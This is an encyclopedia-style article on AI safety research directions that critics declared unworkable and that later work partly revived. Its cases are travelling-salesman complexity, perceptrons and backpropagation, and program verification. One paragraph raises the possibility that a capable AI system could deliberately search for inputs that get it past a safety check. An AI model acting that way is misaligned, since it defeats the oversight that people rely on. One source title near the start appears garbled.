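# Alignment research directions declared unworkable and later revived

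## What it means to declare a research direction unworkable

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers disagree about which lines of work deserve effort, and respected figures have at times said flatly that one of them cannot work. In some of those cases, other researchers returned to the rejected idea, often many years later, and achieved at least part of what the critics had ruled out. This pattern is older than AI safety. It began with the first neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s and continues in arguments that were still open in late 2026.

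A *dismissal* is an influential claim that a research direction cannot work or is not worth pursuing. A *revival* is renewed work on a dismissed direction that produces results the dismissal gave people reason not to expect. A respected researcher who says that a safety approach cannot work may be relying on anything from a mathematical proof to a hunch, and listeners often cannot tell which. This matters because a field with few researchers can lose a useful method by giving up too early or lose years by carrying on too long.

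### Alignment, neural networks and proofs about programs

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including in situations the developers never tried. This is hard because of how people build these systems. A neural network is a program that computes its output using stored numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of weights, and no programmer picks them by hand. In training, software runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers know the training procedure, but they learn how the network behaves mostly by trying it out, and a network that does well on every example in a test can still do badly on the next input.

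A formal proof about a program offers more than a test can because it covers every possible run. Researchers first write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the program always meets it. For a sorting program, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so a careful author also requires the output to contain exactly the items of the input. When a machine checks the logic, computer scientists call the work *formal verification*. The usual tool is a *proof assistant* such as Lean, which checks each step of a proof.

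The proof covers inputs that nobody tried, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen specification. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns of a similar problem in computer-checked mathematics, where people can translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly and Lean then verifies a different theorem from the one they meant.

### Theorems and the inputs they cover

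Critics dismiss research directions on four grounds: a theorem, a failed experiment, an argument from cost, or expert judgement. The strongest is a theorem, specifically an *impossibility result*, which is a proof that no method can do a stated task under stated assumptions. More money or ingenuity can't overcome a correct proof, so researchers work under different assumptions or find that they need a slightly different task.

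The most common mismatch is between "no method works on every input" and "no method works on the inputs we have". Theorists usually study the *worst case*, the hardest possible input, while engineers care about the inputs that usually occur. The travelling salesman problem shows how large the difference can be. The task is to find the shortest tour that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. Even 49 cities allow about 6 × 10^60 tours, too many to check one by one.

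Computer scientists classify such problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. They count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances.

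A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has published a proof. If they differ, no fast method finds the shortest tour for every list of cities, but the shortest tour can still be found for some lists of thousands of cities. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with software that works "just fine on the problems we actually care about".

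In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found a tour through 49 American cities and proved that no tour was shorter. In 2005 and 2006, a program called Concorde did the same for 85,900 points from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* still listed this in August 2022 as the largest instance anyone had solved. With that result, every problem in TSPLIB, a standard collection of challenge problems, had been solved, so the success does not depend on one unusually easy input.

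Concorde builds on the 1954 method. It starts with an easier problem in which each link between two cities gets a number between 0 and 1, instead of being either in the tour or not, and the numbers at each city must add up to 2. The shortest solution to this problem is never longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower bound. That solution is usually not a tour, and may consist of several separate loops. The program then adds a constraint that every tour obeys and this solution breaks, such as requiring any group of cities to have at least two links to the rest. It solves the problem again, and the bound rises. When progress stalls, the program splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

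Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report the figures for the large case in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. A separate program, which searches for good tours without proving anything about them, had already found a tour of length 142,382,641. With 18,312 constraints in place, the lower bound was about 142,381,678, less than one part in 100,000 below the tour's length. Splitting the problem into cases closed the remaining gap. The whole computation used more than 136 years of processor time, and checking the finished proof took about 569 hours.

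The worst case that theorists warned about does exist. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) built lists of cities designed to defeat the method. On these lists, a solver needs exponentially many of the constraints that rule out separate loops. If it uses fewer, the model returns a disconnected solution shorter than any real tour. Concorde's solving times also grow exponentially on these lists, but it still solved every problem in TSPLIB.

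Whether an impossibility result matters more than success on typical inputs depends on who chooses the inputs. A chip designer doesn't choose a layout to make the problem hard. But an attacker who wants an AI system to misbehave deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail, and a capable AI system trying to get past a safety check could do the same. Success on typical inputs is therefore a weaker answer to an impossibility result in some safety problems than in logistics.

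Theory can also change without a change in practice. Many hardness results are conditional on an unproved assumption. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced one such assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. Under the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

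In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which falls below cn for any constant c > 0 once n is large enough. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The result also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best guaranteed algorithms still need roughly 2^n steps. The hardness results that depended on the hypothesis have lost that support, but Fortnow notes that they may still be true.

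Other theorems show that a technique cannot reach a goal, but leave open whether another technique could. Gasarch describes results of the form "technique X will not suffice to prove Y". The classic example uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no argument that works unchanged for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP. Such a result is a reason to drop the technique but not the goal. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorems about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, are the best-known case in AI where the theorems were sound but the wider conclusion drawn from them was a matter of judgement.

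### Failed experiments, costs and expert judgement

A failed experiment shows that one version of a method, with particular data, a particular computer and a certain amount of effort, did not produce the result. This is a much weaker claim than that the method cannot work. The difference matters a lot for neural networks, since a network that fails at one size may succeed at a larger one. Failures are stronger evidence against a method when several groups have tried quite different versions, and stronger still when somebody can explain why all of them failed, because the explanation also covers versions that nobody has tried.

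Even a long run of failures does not settle whether a research direction is unworkable. Gasarch thinks that if AI systems worked on a mathematical problem for ten years without solving it, mathematicians probably still could not assume that known techniques are inadequate. The systems would not have made every connection between the branches of mathematics in that time, and the companies might have stopped trying. The second reason applies equally to human research. After a direction is dismissed, few people run the experiments that could prove the dismissal wrong, and the lack of new successes then looks like confirmation.

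Some critics accept that a method could work but object that it would take too much computing, too much labour or too large a loss of performance. Such objections are often right at the time. How long they stay right depends on whether the work required is fixed or grows with the size of the problem. Faster computers eventually make a large but fixed amount of work manageable, but they help little when the work grows exponentially. If each extra city in a travelling salesman problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster handles only about ten more cities. Going from 49 cities to 85,900 therefore needed better mathematics as well as better hardware. Whether a method takes too much work also depends on the value of the result. Using 136 years of processor time would be absurd for planning a delivery round, but it might be reasonable for a guarantee about a system that could do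 great damage.

When no theorem, experiment or cost estimate settles whether a research direction can work, funders and students have to rely on expert judgement. That judgement can draw on years of unwritten experience, but it has a poor record as proof of impossibility. Gasarch, for example, repeatedly forecast when the Unique Games Conjecture, the claim that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute, would be proved. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 Gasarch guessed 2026, which was right. But by January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof to take another ten or twenty years, and OpenAI released one that October.

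Experts in the same field can contradict each other. Basu and Sabin report that on 25 November 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Eight days later, in Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicted that no human or machine would produce one in Fortnow's lifetime. Fortnow argued that a proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and that nobody understands computation well enough to do so. A reader named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, where a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians eventually proved it. Fortnow may still be right about P and NP, but Patrick's reply shows that "I cannot see how anyone would do this" is weak evidence, because people who lived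 before the key technique existed would have felt the same.

Fortnow had made a more cautious forecast in the Computational Complexity post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He conceded that several of the field's central assumptions might be false, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. One of these assumptions, a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis, was disproved ten years later along with the original hypothesis, which shows that a forecast about the near future can be correct without indicating what is possible.

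In practice, critics mix these grounds. They typically cite a theorem and then judge that its assumptions fit the practical problem, often without saying that this is a separate claim. Revivals tend to begin when researchers dispute that judgement while still accepting the theorem.

### Three kinds of revival

The word "revival" can cover quite different degrees of success. In the fullest kind, researchers achieve the original aim by the original method. The traveling salesman solver Concorde comes close to this. Like Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson in 1954, it finds a shortest tour and proves that no tour is shorter, using a much extended version of their technique. A critic who had said that the technique would never handle large problems would have been wrong about the technique itself.

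Sometimes researchers reach the original aim by a new method. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes an example from geometry, the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI raised it to six in 2026 by showing that any five-colouring could be turned into a better-behaved kind of colouring, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch had at first assumed that a clever search had found a larger network. A critic could have been right that searching for networks would lead no further, but would have been wrong to give up on the question.

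The third possibility is that researchers adopt an easier goal but keep the old name. The program that first found the shortest 85,900-city tour could not prove that no shorter one existed. Someone who called the problem solved at that point would have replaced the goal of finding the shortest tour and proving that it is the shortest with the goal of finding a very good one. A very good tour is often all that anyone needs, but the change matters when people use the result to answer a critic. Suppose that researchers set out to prove an AI system safe, hear that this is impossible, and later prove one property of one component. Their work may be excellent, but it doesn't refute the critic's claim about the whole system.

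### Four questions for each case

Separating these possibilities takes four questions.

1. **What did the critic claim?** "No method can do this for every input" and "this is not worth a student's time" are different claims, and later retellings tend to turn the modest one into the sweeping one.
2. **What did the evidence cover?** A theorem has assumptions, an experiment has a scale, a cost estimate has a date, and a forecast depends on what the forecaster knew.
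3. **What changed?** Researchers may have found a new idea, gained faster computers or more data, or dropped an assumption. They may also have changed the goal.
4. **How much did the revival recover?** The measure is the original aim. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers recovered exact answers, with proofs, for every problem in a demanding collection. They did not recover a fast method that works on every list of cities, and if P and NP differ they never will.

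## Perceptrons and the first rejection of neural networks, 1958 to 1986

The first neural network to attract wide public attention was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, asked how a brain stores information and how that information affects recognition and behaviour. The proposed answer was a machine that makes decisions by adding up evidence. Its basic unit takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs 1 if

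w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise. The number θ is the unit's threshold.

Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had a "retina" of 400 inputs in a 20 × 20 grid. The retina fed 512 association units, each receiving signals from up to 40 inputs, and these fed eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units, while the connections from the retina stayed as the builders had set them.

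The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only when the output is wrong. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the machine adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it does the reverse. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, this procedure reaches such a set after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, at first didn't believe the theorem. He later accepted it but began to worry about the tasks for which no such weights exist.

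According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), Rosenblatt said in 1958 that perceptrons could in principle reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their own existence, but the headlines omitted "in principle". Rosenblatt later complained that such coverage had turned scientists against the project.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit computes it only if its weights and threshold meet four conditions.

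| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy every row, so training cannot find any.

Adding two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Researchers call them hidden units because the task doesn't specify what their outputs should be. Let the hidden unit h₁ output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and let h₂ output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The final unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5. When exactly one input is on, only h₁ is on, so the difference is 1. When both inputs or neither are on, h₁ and h₂ have the same output, so the difference is 0.

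Someone who already knows the answer can easily choose these weights by hand, but a learning machine has to find them from examples. Rosenblatt's rule can't do that because it requires the correct output of every unit it adjusts, and an example gives the correct output only for the final unit, not for h₁ and h₂. J. K. Hawkins wrote in a 1961 review, quoted at length in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to teach those layers.

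### Parity and connectedness

Eight years later, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert developed scattered complaints of this sort into a theory. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analyses a machine whose association units can compute any function of the points they receive from the retina. A final unit takes a weighted sum of their outputs and compares it with a threshold. Without further limits, such a machine could perform any task, since a single association unit could take in the whole retina and compute the answer. Minsky and Papert therefore required the association units to be local. In one version, each unit depends on at most k points, and they called the smallest sufficient k the *order* of the task. In another, all the points that affect a unit must lie within a circle of fixed diameter.

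Some tasks that seem to require looking at the whole figure are easy under these limits. A figure is convex if every point on the straight line between any two of its points is also in the figure, so units that each check three points are enough to test for convexity.

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of active points is odd, and exclusive-or is the two-point case. On a retina of n points, parity has order n, the highest possible, which means that at least one association unit must receive every point. To see why, suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are active, so the perceptron still computes parity if its sum is averaged over all rearrangements. The averaged sum depends only on the number m of active points. It is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, because the number of ways to pick j points out of m is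 a polynomial of degree j. This polynomial must be above the threshold for odd m and not above it for even m, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

A diameter-limited machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, for much the same reason that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. An example is a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another, and a short vertical piece at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both pieces go up, the bottom bar is loose, and if both go down, the top bar is loose. The figure is connected only when one piece goes up and the other goes down.

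No association unit covers both ends, so moving the left piece changes the weighted sum by a fixed amount, whatever happens on the right, and moving the right piece does the same, whatever happens on the left. Each move alone has to raise the sum above the threshold, so both amounts are positive. Making both moves raises the sum further, so the machine wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. Limiting the number of points each unit depends on, instead of the diameter, doesn't help much. For a 100 × 100 retina whose edges wrap round, Minsky and Papert found that some units would need to depend on many hundreds of points.

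These theorems are correct but narrower than the common summary that perceptrons cannot compute parity or connectedness. They concern machines that have one layer of adjustable weights, local association units and no feedback, and that must give the right answer on every possible figure. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that people can't do these tasks at a glance either. For example, nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it is less convincing for a machine meant to be useful because, as Minsky and Papert pointed out, an ordinary computer program handles both tasks easily and needs very little memory for connectedness.

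Block's other objection, which was more important for what followed, was that perceptron researchers regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with several layers, and the theorems did not cover how to train those. Minsky and Papert discussed that subject only in a short passage near the end of the book. They saw no reason to think that the single-layer machine's virtues would carry over, and they considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

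O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's judgement the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was wrong, but they had labelled it as intuition and asked others to test it. The damage came from readers who took the book's theorems as proof of that intuition. Papert complained in 1988 that the AI field had used the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad.

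### Whether the book caused the decline

The usual story is that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Minsky encouraged this version in a 1981 interview, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Papert was more ironic, describing the standard history in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances".

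The dates don't fit well with the story that *Perceptrons* drove researchers away from neural networks. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and followed three American groups through the 1960s, two of which had left the field about three years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could train a network's first layer as long as the second stayed fixed, but found no general rule for training both. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 they moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where the learning rule they had invented for single-layer networks worked very well. It was later used in modems and telephone echo cancellers. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute hit the same obstacle, ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966, and went on to build the robot Shakey with symbolic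 AI, which works by manipulating explicit symbols and rules.

Perceptron researchers already knew about the limits that *Perceptrons* described. Rosenblatt had admitted that a simple perceptron could recognise a square only if the square covered nearly the same part of the retina as one it had already seen. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background. Connectedness is part of the second problem, which he described as one of the most baffling obstacles to progress.

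Funding had also begun to tighten. The growth of American government spending on science slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required the research it funded to have direct military relevance. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, which paid for much of Rosenblatt's work, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. The sums are uncertain. Denicoff remembered the office funding work at $40,000 or $50,000, while a Cornell colleague said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had until recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and had lost that money because of the amendment. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

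Minsky and Papert could still have contributed to the decline, even if their book came late, because Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and had published part of his case in 1961. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the book, and said that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going into misleading applications.

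Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future because symbolic AI was rising, with its own funding and authority. This explains well why so many people accepted a guess about multilayer networks as if it were a theorem. But it gives too little weight to what the interviewees said about the decline itself. Widrow and Rosen both described working hard on a technical problem they couldn't solve, so research would probably have slowed even without the book.

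*Perceptrons* and the success of symbolic AI more plausibly affected how long the field stayed small. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered Minsky and Papert as hostile and their influence as dampening. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Grossberg and others in the United States still worked on neural networks during the 1970s, though their work was often closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI.

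### How backpropagation trains hidden units

Soon after the book appeared, Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tried to solve the training problem. He recalled visiting Minsky in 1970 or 1971 with a method for passing error information backwards through a network. The method required units whose output varied smoothly. According to Werbos, Minsky replied that every neural modeller knew neurons were all-or-nothing devices, and said the work was not promising. Werbos put the method into a 1974 thesis that applied it to conventional forecasting, and few people working on neural networks noticed.

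Earlier units lacked a smooth output. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the output and occasionally flips it, which doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The output of an S-shaped function such as y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the unit's weighted sum, always changes a little when x does. Calculus can then show how much each weight in the network contributed to the error.

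*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made this approach widely known as backpropagation. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Run the network forwards and record the output y of every unit.
2. Compare the final outputs with the desired outputs d. The error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)².
3. For each output unit j, compute δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ). This is the rate at which the error changes as the unit's weighted sum changes.
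4. For each hidden unit i, compute δᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) · Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ, where wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j and the sum runs over all the units that i feeds. Repeat this layer by layer towards the input.
5. Change each weight wⱼᵢ by −ε · δⱼ · yᵢ, where ε is a small positive number.

The fourth step calculates an error signal for hidden units, which Rosenblatt's rule could not do. A hidden unit has no desired output, but its effect on the error is the sum of its effects through the units it feeds, which the procedure has already calculated. In their experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues added up the weight changes over all the examples before applying them, and used momentum, which carries part of each change over into the next.

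Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tested back-propagation by training a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre, a task no network without a hidden layer can do. A network with two hidden units learned it after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign for mirrored positions in the row, so symmetrical patterns cancelled out. Within each half, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every possible half-row a different total, so only symmetrical patterns cancel.

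A second network learned facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", and it answered the remaining four correctly. Individual hidden units had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the training data did not label these features. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so what the network learned from one family helped it with the other.

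Rumelhart and colleagues had no convergence theorem like the one Minsky and Papert had wondered about. Backpropagation can get stuck at a *local minimum*, a set of weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. In their experience this was rarely a serious problem and happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections let backpropagation get around these minima.

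In 1988 Papert wrote that the 1986 experiments were toy-sized, that nobody had shown the method would survive at realistic scale, and that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. The worry about scale was reasonable on the evidence available in 1986, and it took much larger networks to answer it. The remark about 1970 is awkward for Papert's side, though, because it means that the field had the computers and money to test the "sterile" judgement but lacked people who both knew the idea and wanted to use it on neural networks.

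The revival brought back Rosenblatt and Widrow's aim from the early 1960s of building a network that learns in more than one layer. The theorems about single-layer perceptrons remained true but no longer mattered much to people who could train hidden units.

### A hardness theorem that did not stop practice

Blum and Rivest (1988) soon raised a new theoretical concern in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. They considered a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, all with sharp thresholds. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example in a given list correctly. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every list of examples.

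Blum and Rivest's proof encodes another NP-complete problem, *set splitting*, as a training set. The problem is to decide whether some items can be divided into two groups so that none of the given subsets lies entirely within one group. Blum and Rivest assigned one input to each item. The network must give a positive answer when all inputs are off, a negative answer when exactly one is on, and a positive answer when the active inputs are exactly the members of a given subset. Each of the two hidden units draws one flat boundary through the space of inputs, and together the boundaries must cut off all the negative examples and none of the positive ones. The items whose examples are cut off by the first boundary form one group, and the rest form the other. If a given subset fell entirely within one group, the same boundary would also cut off the example for the whole subset, which must stay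 positive. Weights that fit every example therefore exist exactly when a valid split exists. Six further examples prevent the output unit from combining the boundaries in some other way.

Blum and Rivest saw the result as evidence that training is intrinsically difficult, and noted that backpropagation was very slow in practice. But the theorem is about the worst case for a network fixed in advance, and an engineer whose network won't learn can try a bigger one. Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example in which a larger machine is easier to train. If the output unit computes exclusive-or, training the three-node network is still NP-complete when inputs may take three values. But a single perceptron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples that such a network can, and there is a fast method for finding its weights.

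Allowing some mistakes does not always remove the difficulty. Stephen Judd had shown in 1987 that for certain networks the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. Engineers could still train networks in practice because, as with the travelling salesman problem, they did not have to deal with the training sets and networks that theorists had built to be hard.

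The difficulty of training also depends on the type of unit. Blum and Rivest left open whether their theorem holds for the smooth units that backpropagation uses, and guessed that it does. DasGupta (1994) proved a similar result for one kind of continuous unit, but noted that the problem becomes trivial for some S-shaped functions. DasGupta (1995) added that the three-node network with that continuous unit can be trained quickly if the number of inputs is fixed. Later, when engineers were already training networks with billions of weights, Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that, for neural networks in general, finding weights with a total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect that problem to lie outside NP, which would make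 optimal training harder in the worst case than the travelling salesman problem.

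## The case against proving programs correct, 1977 to 2016

Ten years after *Perceptrons*, three computer scientists argued that another line of research, proving programs correct, was bound to fail. Minsky and Papert had supported their guess about larger networks with theorems about small ones. The new critics argued mainly from human behavior, saying that nobody would want to read a proof about a program, so nobody would have good reason to believe one.

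### What a proof adds to tests

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), McCarthy writes that Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, and that Floyd published their method in general form in 1967. In this method, the programmer picks a point in the program, writes a statement about the data, and proves that the statement is true whenever the computer reaches that point.

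W. D. Maurer of George Washington University gave an example in a 1979 letter, printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* in Communications of the ACM. An eleven-line program sorts 100 numbers by moving a marker along the list, starting at position 1. At each step, it compares the number at the marker with the next one. If the two are in order, the marker moves one place right. If they aren't, the program swaps them and moves the marker one place left, or one place right if it is at position 1. The program stops when the marker reaches position 100.

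A sorting program meets its specification if it stops and leaves the list in ascending order, with the same numbers it started with. A tester can try thousands of lists, but a proof covers all of the roughly 9 × 10^157 orders in which 100 different numbers can be arranged.

The numbers stay the same because the program only swaps them. The proof that they end up in order uses the statement "the numbers from position 1 to position I are in ascending order". This is true at the start, when it covers a single number. If the next pair is in order, the sorted stretch grows by one. If the program swaps a pair and moves left, it has not touched the numbers up to the marker's new position, so they are still sorted. A swap at position 1 puts the first two numbers in order. The statement therefore holds at every comparison, and when the marker reaches 100, it covers the whole list.

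It is harder to see why the program stops, because the marker wanders back and forth. Maurer's solution was to count the pairs of numbers, anywhere in the list, that are in the wrong order. If U is that count, the quantity 2U − I + 99 falls at every step:

| Step | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, marker moves right | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, marker moves left | −1 | −1 | −1 |
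| Swap at position 1, marker moves right | −1 | +1 | −3 |

The quantity is never negative, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99 at every comparison. A whole number can't keep falling forever without dropping below zero, so the program stops. The quantity starts at 9,998 at most, so no list needs more than 9,999 comparisons.

### Proofs that nobody would read

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote about the software that companies and governments use. They did not deny that small programs could be proved correct. They began with how mathematicians come to trust a theorem.

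They quoted an estimate that mathematicians publish about 200,000 theorems a year. Most attract no attention. A few survive because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, find simpler versions and use the result elsewhere. These readers also find mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Even experts can miss errors when a proof is mostly calculation. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's proof.

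De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never get this kind of attention because they are long and shallow. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer could only believe the result blindly. They also ruled out a fully automatic verifier, partly because logicians had shown that some simple statements have only impossibly long formal proofs.

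They also objected that a formal specification of a complex system may be as large as the system itself. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates, whereas a child can understand the statement of the four-colour theorem. Somebody also has to translate informal wishes into the specification, and no formal proof can check that translation. Their other objection was that real software changes constantly. Since altering one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to believe that a proof would carry over to a version that differed by a line, or that proofs of the parts could be combined into a proof of the whole.

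Some supporters of verification conceded most of this but still wanted to use it for air-traffic control and missile systems. De Millo and colleagues rejected even this use, because high stakes did not change their belief in "the basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough and flexible enough" for real work. They also feared that proofs would lead to carelessness, and quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

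The claim grew stronger in two years. In the conference version of January 1977, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said that verification "as perceived by a large segment of the computer science community" would fail, but that social mechanisms might make it more like real mathematics. In the 1979 article they said it was bound to fail, although they ended by conceding that they might be "wholly wrong" and asking only that verification not become the sole approach. They offered little evidence for so broad a conclusion. A University of Edinburgh teaching note, *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, lists informal arguments from experience and one short example of a statement that a verifier would have to prove.

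### Dijkstra, Lamport and Maurer reply

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, answered the conference version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He wrote that proofs had already greatly increased confidence in particular programs, and that researchers did discuss them. He argued that the critics had made proofs look unfit for discussion by describing only long, ugly ones, with about 66 lines of proof for each line of program.

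Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, objected in 1979 that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". The journal issue that carried the article by De Millo and colleagues also set out rules for publishing programs, which required indentation and comments but no argument that the program worked. In a letter to the journal, Lamport asked that authors supply one, to the ordinary informal standard of mathematics. In a later note on the *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that the journal had printed this plea as a rebuttal and that nobody seemed to have noticed what it asked for. Lamport credited De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations, but accused them of comparing sensible engineers with only the most naive advocates of verification, of whom there were "quite a few".

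Maurer's reply was the most thorough. It distinguished *program correctness*, whether a program meets its specification, from *specification correctness*, whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved, and Maurer expected most of the bugs left in a verified program to be errors in the specification, such as sending a customer a cheque for $0.00 because the specification didn't forbid it.

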